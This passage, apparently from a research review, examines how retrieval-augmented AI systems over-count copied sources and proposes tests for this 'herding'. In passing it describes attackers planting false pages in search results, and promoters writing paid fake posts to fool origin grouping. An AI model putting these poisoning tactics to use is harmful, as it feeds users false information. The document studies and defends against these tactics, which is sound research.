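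Diversity reranking goes further and prefers pages that differ from those already chosen. A common rule, maximal marginal relevance, picks the page with the highest value of

λ · relevance − (1 − λ) · similarity,

where similarity means the page's closest resemblance to any page already chosen, and λ sets the balance. Suppose that λ is 0.5, each forum post has a relevance of 0.9 and the posts have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The test report has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3 to the posts. After choosing one post, the rule gives another post a score of 0 and the report a score of 0.15, so it picks the report.

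That is a good result, but the rule would do the same for a bad page. Suppose the five posts were instead five careful, independent tests that all support "yes", and the report were one casual post that supports "no". If the relevance and similarity figures stay the same, a system with room for two pages will show the model one test and the casual post. With the same reliabilities as before, all six pages favour "yes" by 683 to 1, but the two chosen pages favour it by only 2.7 to 1, so the probability of "yes" falls from 99.9% to 73%. This is false balance, in which a weak minority view looks almost as well supported as a strong majority view.

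| Method | Five reworded copies against one test report | Five independent tests against one casual post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-duplicate removal | May keep all five copies | Usually keeps all five tests |
| Diversity reranking with two places | One copy and the report | One test and the casual post |
| Grouping by origin | One origin against one | Five origins against one |

Grouping gives the right count in both columns, but only if the groups are right. A retriever that mistook five independent posts for copies would discard good evidence, as the strongest models did when Shao and colleagues told them to use only the first report from each source. The model that writes the answer could not correct the mistake, because it would never see the missing pages. Promoters could also exploit grouping by having a paid service write 13 posts that each described a different invented test, since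 these would look like 13 origins.

Recent work on provenance, meaning where information comes from, covers only parts of this problem. *ProvenAI* (2026) applies provenance to the citations in generated answers, which can show which page supports a sentence but not where that page got the claim. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* examines the sources but does not measure whether its decisions change any answers. The tests by Pandey and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues predate today's language models, so they can't show how random promotion or copy detection would affect an AI answer.

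## Changing how the model uses what it reads

Good retrieval puts the test report in the prompt, but the model still has to weigh that one document against five others. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), two models answered questions from a memory that held both an outdated statement and its correction. The outdated statement did more harm than an unrelated statement of the same size. Whenever it turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave the outdated value. But many of the outdated values matched common knowledge and the corrections were invented, so the models may have relied partly on their training.

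Wrong documents can also override the correct answers a model has learned. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on questions it could answer correctly from memory. With wrong documents in the prompt, it got only 20–32% of them right, depending on the question set. Special training raised this to 66–90%.

### Answering before reading

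One way to protect a model's own knowledge is to have it answer from memory before it sees any documents and estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The model then reads the documents and estimates how strongly they favour each answer, and the system multiplies the two sets of odds.

In the battery example, the report and the copied posts together favour "no" by 2.7 to 1, so the probability of "yes" is 27%. Suppose the model also has information about how similar batteries age, and that information alone gives "no" a probability of 70%, or odds of 2.3 to 1. Multiplying the two odds gives 6.2 to 1 in favour of "no", which lowers the probability of "yes" to 14%.

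This works only if the model's knowledge is separate from the documents. If the model gives "yes" a 60% probability because its training data included the early post, its first answer is effectively another copy of that post. Multiplying it in would raise the probability of "yes" from 27% to 36%, when it should stay at 27%. A first answer can also be out of date. If the manufacturer changed the battery after the model's training ended, the answer may describe the old version. A first answer should therefore get more weight when the model can work it out, or when the facts rarely change, than when the question is about something like a current product.

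*NOVA* (2026) describes a method that trains models to fall back on their own knowledge when retrieved passages conflict. The paper notes that this knowledge may be out of date and that the contradicting passage may be right. The method is meant to make the model's stated confidence more accurate, not to pick the right source every time.

Models don't always keep outdated answers. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) tested models by giving them a factual document that contradicted a wrong answer they had given from memory. In the main results, the models kept their wrong answer in at most 6.2% of cases. They were more likely to keep it if it also appeared in the document. If a model's wrong answer from memory were "yes", all five battery posts would contain it.

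Several systems use a version of this approach. *Astute RAG* (2024) has the model write down what it knows as extra passages, compares these with the retrieved ones and answers from whichever group seems most reliable. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had models state the documents' answer and their own, find the claim on which the two conflict, and resolve the conflict. With documents altered to mislead, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 78.1% of questions correctly this way, compared with 63.0% in a standard system. It answered 73.5% correctly when simply instructed to override the documents if they conflicted with established facts, so most of the gain didn't require the full procedure. The model could also already see the documents when it gave its own answer, so they may have influenced that answer.

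Showing a model its first answer creates a different problem, because the model becomes less likely to change that answer when advice contradicts it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave them advice from another model, with its accuracy stated, before asking for a final answer. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 85.0% of the time if the first answer was hidden, but only 39.2% of the time if it was visible.

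The model weighed the advice incorrectly whether or not it could see its first answer. Compared with Bayes' rule, its final confidence in that answer was 30 percentage points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. With no advice, displaying the answer made the model 21 points overconfident. The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. A system could therefore store the first answer outside the prompt and use ordinary software to combine the odds, although the researchers didn't test that design.

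How firmly models hold on to their first answers also varies by model and task. According to *DERELAB* (2026), when new information had changed the right answer, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of conversations on problems involving general rules with exceptions and in 5% on problems about inherited properties. GPT-5-mini almost never did so on either type of problem.

### One answer per document

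A system can also keep the documents apart while the model reads them. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced this approach, which they call "isolate-then-aggregate", in a system named RobustRAG. They wanted to stop an attacker who plants a few false pages among the search results. It works as follows:

1. Split the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each.
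2. Have the model answer the question separately from each group, or reply "I don't know" if the group doesn't help.
3. Combine the answers with a rule that limits how much any one group can contribute.

For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. For short written answers, it counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords and has the model write a final answer from the rest. A third version combines the models' word-by-word predictions while writing the answer.

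If one answer leads the vote by more votes than the attacker has pages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. With ten passages, one of them malicious, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and to up to 38% of short-answer questions about recent news. Without an attack, accuracy was close to that of a standard system in most tests.

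The guarantee depends on useful passages outnumbering malicious ones, and it falls to zero when five of the ten are malicious. The battery example fails this condition even though nobody is attacking. Each of the five posts produces a "yes" and the report produces a "no", so "yes" wins by five votes to one. Isolation prevents the repeated text from influencing how the model reads the report, but the vote still counts every copy. "Yes" would win even if the system found three additional careful test reports.

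Counting keywords has the same weakness. In the settings that Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, a keyword survives if its count is at least

min(0.2 × n, 3),

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Six documents give a threshold of 1.2, so the system discards any keyword that appears in only one answer. "Lasting damage" would go, and the model would write its final answer without the one finding that should have changed it.

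Later systems choose documents or combine answers differently. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a method for finding a large set of documents that don't contradict one another, taking their rank or reliability into account. The five posts form such a set, and the report contradicts all of them. *PRA-RAG* (2026) and *RAGSentinel* (2026) also describe systems with provable guarantees, but these guarantees concern planted pages and don't establish that the honest pages are independent of one another.

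More elaborate rules for combining sources can also amount to voting. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) adapts a method that maps how documents support and attack each other's claims. When every document had equal weight, the adapted method picked the most common answer.

Grouping the documents by origin before the vote would fix the count but leave a tie. To reach "probably not", the system also has to give the report more weight than the early post.

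### Debate between documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, which keeps the reasons behind each answer that a vote would discard. It assigns each document to a separate agent, a copy of the same model that answers from that document alone. Another model, the aggregator, summarises the answers and explains its conclusion. The agents read this summary and may defend or revise their answers. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

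Each agent answers once before it sees the other agents' views, and then it sees them only through the summary. For the battery question, the report's agent could cite measurements, while the agents for the posts would have little to cite beyond the same two weeks of use, and a good aggregator might detect this difference.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on FaithEval, a set of questions whose documents include misinformation. They also tested it on their own set, RAMDocs, which also includes irrelevant documents and questions with several right answers. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and none of the wrong ones.

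| Model | FaithEval, all documents in one prompt | FaithEval, MADAM-RAG | RAMDocs, all documents in one prompt | RAMDocs, MADAM-RAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.3% | 43.1% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.5% | 57.7% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.0% | 38.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Debate helped a lot with misinformation alone but much less with the mixture. These models are also old, and a current model might do better with a single prompt.

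Two further tests with Llama varied how many documents supported each answer. In the first, two answers were both right, but one had a single supporting document and the other had up to three. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, while MADAM-RAG's was steadier. In the second test, which was closer to the battery example, two right answers had one document each and a wrong answer had up to three. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG also became less accurate but remained the most accurate method.

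Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the agents or the aggregator could recognise that several documents share an origin. The method can also require many more calls to a model, such as 21 instead of one for six documents and three rounds.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to find the correct answer when only a minority gives it. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted.

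Suppose that 100 battery owners take part, and 65 say "yes". They have never heard of the test report and expect 90% of people to agree with them. The 35 who say "no" have read the report but know that most people haven't, so they expect 80% to say "yes". The average prediction is

0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 80% = 86.5%.

Only 65% say "yes". The other 35% say "no", compared with the predicted 13.5%, so the rule selects "no". It works here because the people who know about the report also know about the popular mistake, while the others know only the popular view. If people predict badly, the rule can also select a fringe belief. For example, if 10% of owners held a false belief that the group expected only 5% to hold, the rule would select that belief.

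Web pages rarely include such predictions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the rule to groups of language models by estimating the predictions from how the models' answers usually go together. For each source i and possible answer s, the estimate is the average, over all the other sources j, of

P(source i answers s | source j's actual answer).

Adding these up over all sources gives the expected count of answer s, and the rule picks the answer whose actual count exceeds its expected count by the most.

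A retrieval system could do the same if it had a record of how its sources had answered many earlier questions. Suppose the record shows that the five posters always agree with each other. When test reports said "no", the posters still said "yes" 60% of the time, and when the posters said "yes", test reports agreed 57% of the time. The expected number of "yes" answers for the battery is then about 5.17:

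- The posts contribute 4.6. For each post, the other four predict "yes" with certainty and the report predicts it with a probability of 0.6, which averages 0.92.
- The report contributes 0.57, the probability that the posts predict for it.

There are only five, so the rule selects "no". The posters' agreement counts for little because the system expected it.

The margin is small, and the calculation depends on a track record that most anonymous forum users don't have. A system could keep track records for established sites, or collect answers and predictions from several models. But models trained on the same pages might share the popular mistake, and then none of them would have the minority's information.

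### The cost of resisting a majority

A simpler approach is to tell the model to think for itself. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured the drawbacks of such instructions in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone and then again after being told that a group of other models unanimously gave a different answer. They measured resistance, which is how often a model keeps a right answer when the group is wrong, and receptivity, which is how often it gives up a wrong answer when the group is right.

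Five kinds of prompt each improved either resistance or receptivity at the expense of the other. One, called Reflection, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote another prompt to avoid this tradeoff, asking the model to decide on the merits and favour neither side. It still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. A prompt can make a model trust the group less, but it doesn't give the model a new way to tell whether the group is right.

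On those figures, Reflection improves accuracy only if cases where the model is right and the group is wrong are at least 1.9 times as common as the reverse. Suppose the model alone is right half the time, and the documents agree with each other and are right 80% of the time, independently of the model. Out of 100 questions, only the model would be right on 10 and only the documents would be right on 40. Reflection would gain about 0.8 correct answers and lose about 6.1. Such a prompt would probably do more harm than good in a system that searches because its documents are usually more reliable than the model.

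Reasoning before answering was an exception on some questions. In MMLU subjects where the model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend mainly on recall, it made no clear difference to either. Working through a problem can provide evidence independent of the group, but only if the model can do the work correctly. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up or using a tool would help with other questions too, but they haven't tested this. The battery's test report would be that kind of check if the model examined the measurements rather than counting the report as one more opinion.

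Models gave up 22.8% of their correct MMLU answers for the group's answer, but only 15.3% when one dissenter gave the correct answer. Adding a second wrong answer to the prompt instead had no clear effect on how well models resisted the group. Presenting the group's answer with great certainty made it less persuasive, while adding a one-line reason made it slightly more persuasive.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested four small models with six simulated peers and found that wrong groups influenced the models more than right ones. When the peers were split, the models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones. This rose to 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. The share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose less, from 32.7% when the peers were split to 51.5% when all six were right.

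The comparison may exaggerate the difference. In the split group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. That left less room for improvement when all six were right. As Qu and colleagues point out, the questions a model first got wrong were probably also harder. Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite pattern with larger models.

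| Test | Right answers lost when all peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when all peers were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven question sets (Qu and colleagues) | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| MMLU (Hussain and Nielbo) | 25.1% | 59.6% |
| GPQA, hard science questions (Hussain and Nielbo) | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA, factual recall (Hussain and Nielbo) | 82.2% | 94.3% |

It is therefore doubtful that models are generally easier to mislead than to correct. The studies do agree that making models more resistant to wrong answers also makes them more resistant to right ones. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reconsider their final answer, the share of right answers lost to a wrong group fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but the share of wrong answers corrected by a right group also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. They recommend checking peers' answers against the task instead of counting them as votes.

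Both studies used bare answers from simulated models, while retrieved documents usually contain more evidence. The training against repetition that Schuster and colleagues tested may have a similar drawback when sources are independent.

### What the answer should show

Even a model that weighs its sources well can leave the reader with the wrong impression. For the battery, a good answer might begin: "Probably not. One test measured lasting damage from fast charging. Five forum posts report no problems, but they all seem to rely on one person's experience over two weeks." This answer includes the disagreement, the number of independent origins on each side, and the strongest evidence against the popular view.

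A model that disagrees should say so explicitly and near the top of its answer. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that when users' questions contained factual errors, models' answers averaged 46.7 lines, of which only two or three challenged the error. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably made their beliefs more accurate, and even then they rated the false statement as inaccurate less than half the time. Chinese speakers responded differently, so the best wording may depend on the audience.

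The number of origins will often be an estimate, and the answer should give the reason for it, for example that all five posts mention the same two weeks. If the system can't determine whether the posts are independent, the answer should state this instead of citing "five sources". It should describe the minority evidence in similar detail, because "some users disagree" would hide that the disagreement comes from a measurement.

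Other systems leave the choice to the reader. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) mentions methods that present several answers, each drawn from a different source. This keeps the minority view visible, but a list of five "yes" answers and one "no" would encourage the reader to make the same mistake as the model. If the list had one entry per origin, the reader could compare two weeks of casual use directly with a test that measured damage.

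## How to test a system for herding

Ordinary questions are a weak test for herding, because the majority view is usually right, and so is a system that always repeats it. Suppose that most sources are right on 950 of 1,000 questions, and that the index contains better evidence on 20 of the other 50. A system that always follows the majority scores 95%. One that also uses the better evidence whenever it exists scores 97%. A gap that small could easily have another cause, such as one system being better at reading tables.

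A single answer also doesn't show how much evidence the system has counted. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measures this by giving a model sixteen new observations, then comparing the weight the model still gives its old evidence with the number of old observations. The same approach works for the battery. Before the test report appears, a reader who counts the five copied posts as one source gives "yes" a 60% probability, and a reader who counts them as five gives it 88%, so both answer "yes". After the report, the first reader's probability falls to 27% and the second's only to 65.5%. A tester can detect herding by adding evidence and measuring how far the probability moves, even on questions where the majority is right.

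### What current benchmarks vary

Wang and colleagues' RAMDocs dataset has 500 questions with one to three right answers each. One to three documents support each right answer, and up to two others contain misinformation. The researchers made the misinformation by replacing the right answer in a retrieved page with a wrong one. They varied how many documents supported an answer, but not whether those documents drew on the same source.

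For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Expert annotators labelled the type of conflict in each set of results, and each type has its own expected response. The system should summarise both sides neutrally when opinions or research findings conflict, and ignore any source that contains misinformation. Only five questions fell into the misinformation category, probably because search engines rank such pages low. The labels also don't record whether several results come from the same original source. If the battery debate were labelled as a conflict of opinions or research findings, a neutral summary would get full marks even though it would make one casual report and its copies look as strong as a measurement.

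Some graders check whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes one check that an answer relies on at least two distinct sources and a separate check that those sources are independent. An answer based on the five battery posts would pass the first check and should fail the second.

To isolate herding, a benchmark has to change the number of independent origins while keeping the number of documents the same. Neither RAMDocs nor CONFLICTS does this, but some newer experiments do.

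| Test | What it varies | Do origins vary while the number of documents stays fixed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAMDocs (Wang and colleagues) | Documents per answer, misinformation, irrelevant pages | No |
| CONFLICTS (Cattan and colleagues) | Type of conflict | No |
| GroupQA (Naphade) | Number and order of documents, rewordings against different pages | Yes, but relevance and writing style can change too |
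| Fictional scenarios (Zhang and colleagues) | Source record, event time, order, shared or separate observations | Yes, with two messages |
| Reports of known reliability (Shao and colleagues) | How closely reports from one source are related | Yes, from six independent reports to two |

In the last two experiments, the prompt describes where each report came from. Web pages often omit this information, so a test of a real system also needs documents whose origins the model has to work out.

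The three-part plan below is a proposal that combines methods from published experiments.

### Part one: an urn task with a known answer

The urn experiments on people need little change for a language model. The prompt describes two equally likely states and shows five reports, all in favour of "yes". Each report comes from a test that is right 70% of the time. The model also gets a private measurement that is right 90% of the time and favours "no". There are always five reports, but the prompt varies how many separate tests they come from. If that number is m, the odds in favour of "yes" are

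(0.7 / 0.3)^m × (0.1 / 0.9).

| Separate tests behind the five reports | Probability of "yes" | Better answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.6% | No |
| 2 | 37.7% | No |
| 3 | 58.5% | Yes |
| 4 | 76.7% | Yes |
| 5 | 88.5% | Yes |

A model that always follows the majority fails the first two rows, and one that always trusts its own measurement fails the other three.

This test works only if the model's private signal is stronger than a single report. In the medical and investment tasks of *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, the private signal was exactly as reliable as each adviser, so agreeing with two or more unanimous advisers was always reasonable. Those tasks therefore can't show whether a model abandons stronger evidence.

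A second version tests for cascades directly. The model is given a run of "yes" choices by people who each had a test that is right 70% of the time, saw the earlier choices, and followed their own result when undecided. In this setup, which Bikhchandani and colleagues also use, a cascade begins after two matching choices. Later choices add no evidence, so the odds stay at 5.4 to 1 in favour of "yes" whether the run contains two choices or two hundred. A model that also has a 90% accurate measurement pointing to "no" should therefore give "no" a probability of 62%. If its probability for "yes" rises as the run gets longer, it is wrongly treating the later choices as evidence.

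The model should state a probability as well as an answer. Shao and colleagues score it with

(q − b)²,

where q is the model's probability and b is the exact one. A model that says 65% when the correct figure is 20.6% scores about 0.2, and a perfect answer scores zero. Since the best models in their experiment were almost perfect when the prompt gave all the numbers, part one mainly identifies systems that can't do the weighing at all. A system that passes may still fail to notice copying in ordinary text.

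### Part two: fixed sets of documents

For part two, the tester writes sets of six documents about invented products. Each set has five forum posts that say "yes" and one document that says "no". The standard version resembles the battery example, and every other version changes one factor.

| Factor | Standard version | Changed version | Should the answer change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origins | Four posts repeat the first | Each poster describes their own careful test | Yes, towards the majority |
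| Votes | Hidden | High scores on the five posts | Hardly, if the voters had tested nothing |
| Order | "No" document last | "No" document first | No |
| Age | All documents from the same month | Posts newer than the "no" document | Only if the product may have changed |
| Minority evidence | Careful test | Casual remark | Yes, towards the majority |

The copied and independent posts should have the same length and variety of wording. Otherwise the model might respond to style, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to do when it accepted every false claim that was worded three different ways.

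The tester also needs a rule for what counts as independent. In a medical test, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) counts evidence as independent only if it comes from a different study, trial or group of participants, so a follow-up paper on the same trial doesn't qualify. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) adds that origins depend on the claim. Two articles may rely on the same measurement of a battery's lifespan but have separate evidence about its weight. The tester should record an origin for each claim rather than for each page.

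Unlike in the urn task, the exact reliability of these documents isn't known, so the right answer is partly a matter of judgement. The safest approach is to use cases where the evidence strongly favours one answer, and to keep only those on which several people agree before they see any model's answer.

The tester can blame the majority for a wrong answer only after checking that the model can interpret the minority document correctly. *RAG-Stress* (2026) handles a similar problem by keeping the question and index fixed, editing one statement, and counting how often the model switches to a chosen wrong answer on questions it first got right. In a herding test, the model would first read the "no" document alone, and the tester would count only the sets where it answered "no". The model should do this several times, because one that was right once by luck may be wrong the next time without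 any influence from the posts.

Further changes can show why a system failed. *CUE-R* (2026) describes replacing or duplicating one retrieved item at a time. If the system still answers "yes" after the tester replaces the copies with unrelated pages, repetition isn't the cause. The tester can also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which posts share an origin. A model that can identify the copies but still follows them needs a different fix from one that can't identify them. Zhang and colleagues kept such questions separate from the main decision so that the questions couldn't act as hints.

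The tests so far cover only the model that writes the answer. To test the whole system, the tester can put the same six documents into a private index with a few hundred other pages. If the system answers correctly when the documents are in the prompt but not when it has to search for them, the retriever or reranker probably left out the minority document. Some near-copies should contain an important update, because a system that removes near-duplicates too readily may delete it. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) includes questions that require the system to decide which of two nearly identical documents replaces the other.

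### Part three: worlds in which answers become sources

The last part tests the feedback loop in which the system's answers become sources for later answers. For each question, the tester makes several copies of the private index and has the system answer in each copy for twenty rounds, rewording the question slightly each time. The tester discards every answer in some copies, called independent worlds, and adds each answer as a new page before the next round in the others, called influence worlds. Some influence worlds could also rank pages by how often earlier answers used them, as in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

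The divergence, unpredictability and self-correction measures from that experiment apply here, and because these questions have right answers, the tester can also count errors. After round ten, the tester gives half of the influence worlds a page that corrects the popular claim. The other half continue without it, which shows how much the answers would have changed anyway.

In some worlds the popular claim should be true and the "correction" false, so that a system that believes every correction doesn't look ideal.

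### Four scores

- The override rate covers sets in which the private evidence is stronger than the evidence behind the majority. It is the share of them in which the system gives the majority's answer.
- The wrongful-resistance rate covers sets in which the majority is justified. It is the share of them in which the system rejects the majority's answer.
- The excess effect of copies is the share of majority answers when the prompt contains a post and four copies of it, minus the share when four unrelated pages of the same length replace the copies. The minority document is present both times, and the ideal value is zero.
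- Recovery is the share of the damage that a correction undoes.

"Unsure" needs a separate count, since it may be the best answer in close cases.

Recovery is calculated as

(w − c) / (w − i),

where w is the error rate in influence worlds without a correction, c is the rate in those with one, and i is the rate in independent worlds. It is useful only when w is clearly higher than i. In the simulation by Yu, Wang and colleagues, recovery was about 34% with the refutation and 70% with the direct notice, if i is the share of false claims that the model accepted when asked directly.

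The override rate would be misleading without the wrongful-resistance rate, because a system could reduce overriding to zero by always siding with the minority. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites work that found people also wrongly resist the majority, but only when their own information conflicts with what others have done. The test sets for both rates therefore need a real conflict between the majority and the private evidence.

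The numbers in this table are invented to show how the scores work together.

| Score (invented numbers) | System A | System B | System C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on ordinary questions | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Override rate | 36 of 120 (30%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 18 of 120 (15%) |
| Wrongful-resistance rate | 6 of 120 (5%) | 7 of 120 (6%) | 42 of 120 (35%) |
| Excess effect of copies | 22 points | 3 points | 2 points |
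| Recovery | 35% | 80% | 85% |

The three systems are about equally accurate on ordinary questions. A herds, probably because it responds strongly to copies. B overrides good evidence half as often as A and still accepts justified majorities. C has the same override rate as B, but only because it distrusts majorities in general. If the majority were justified in nine out of ten conflicts, C would be wrong in 33% of them, far more than B (6.8%) or even A (7.5%).

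### How many questions are enough

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, a test needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

question sets per arm, meaning for each system or each version of the documents. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For override rates of 15% and 30%, this is 7.84 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, or 118. A slightly stricter formula gives 121, so about 120 sets per arm is a reasonable target. Wrongful resistance needs its own 120, because it uses different sets.

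Even then, the estimates are rough. The 15-point difference between A and B would have a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 25 points. Telling 15% from 20% would take about 900 sets per arm. Telling the 95% system from the 97% one would take about 1,500 ordinary questions per arm.

Using the same sets in both arms usually helps because differences in difficulty cancel out. If 18% of sets changed to the majority's answer between two versions and 3% changed the other way, about 70 sets would be enough. Metales and colleagues used this kind of paired comparison with 80 claims. They also adjusted for making 112 comparisons, because with that many, some would look significant by chance. A tester should choose one or two main comparisons in advance.

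Repeated answers to the same question are partly dependent, so asking each question five times doesn't turn 120 sets into 600. The formula for partly dependent sources also applies here. If the answers have a correlation of 0.8, five of them are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. A tester who counted all five would make the same mistake as a model that counts copied posts. In part three, the answers within a world influence one another, so the tester should compare worlds, not individual answers.

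Cost probably won't be the main obstacle for the first two parts. Shao and colleagues paid $99.45 for 57,600 answers from four commercial models, though their prompts were short and the models did not search.

### What can distort the results

A document's position can matter more than its content. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 percentage points, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.2. Changing the dates of the reported events shifted their choices by 52.3 and 99.8 points, respectively. A test should therefore present each set of documents in several orders and vary dates and positions separately.

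The effect of a longer prompt can also be mistaken for an effect of repetition. Llama 3.2 accepted 71% of false claims when Metales and colleagues presented three copies of each, but only 44% when they presented ten. The longer prompt probably caused most of the drop, because acceptance fell to 40% when the researchers instead added seven unrelated reports to the three copies. Another model, phi4, sometimes ran out of space for its answer when given five or ten reports, and the researchers counted those cases as not accepting the claim. A tester should match prompt lengths and check for unfinished answers.

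A model can't already know the answers to questions about invented products. The tester can confirm this by asking each question without any documents. But the model also can't use its own knowledge, which is sometimes its best protection against false claims. When the prompt contained three copies of each false claim, phi4 accepted 90% of claims about invented people but only 24% of those that contradicted known facts. Results for invented items therefore probably exaggerate how often a system would herd on familiar subjects, so the test should also include some real questions.

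A model may also recognise the test and behave more carefully than usual. An urn problem with stated probabilities is obviously an exercise, and six neat documents with one dissenter may be nearly as obvious. Zhang and colleagues wrote 80 of their 500 scenarios in more natural prose, but these were still artificial. A better check is to change one document in saved search results for real user questions and compare the scores with those from the artificial sets. About half of the sets should have a justified majority, so that a model can't score well by always siding with the lone dissenter.

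On a live system, the search results can change even if the tester changes nothing. When Goyal and colleagues repeated their questions on Reddit Answers, two runs used identical sources for only 41.8% of pairs in large communities and 24.6% in small ones. They kept the gaps between runs short because new posts and votes would have added differences over days or weeks. A tester who adds votes to a page and sees a different answer therefore needs to know how often the answer changes without any new votes. Alternating runs with and without the added votes helps, as does saving every page the system used. Companies can also replace a model without notice, so Shao and colleagues recommend rerunning both conditions on saved material at regular intervals.

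The most realistic test would plant a false claim about a real battery on popular forums and check whether AI systems preferred it to a published test report. Nobody should run this test, because people might act on the claim and ruin their batteries, or worse. Removing the posts afterwards wouldn't reliably undo the harm, since AI platforms can go on citing deleted posts. Planting votes on real posts would mislead readers too. Harmless invented topics, like those Liu, Hong and colleagues used, are safer, but they give a system no established evidence to override.

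A private index avoids these problems but is less realistic. For live systems, a tester can record answers before and after a real product recall or retraction, when the popular claim and the better evidence already exist. This test has no control group, but the tester can also ask about similar products that weren't recalled to see whether the answers were changing anyway.
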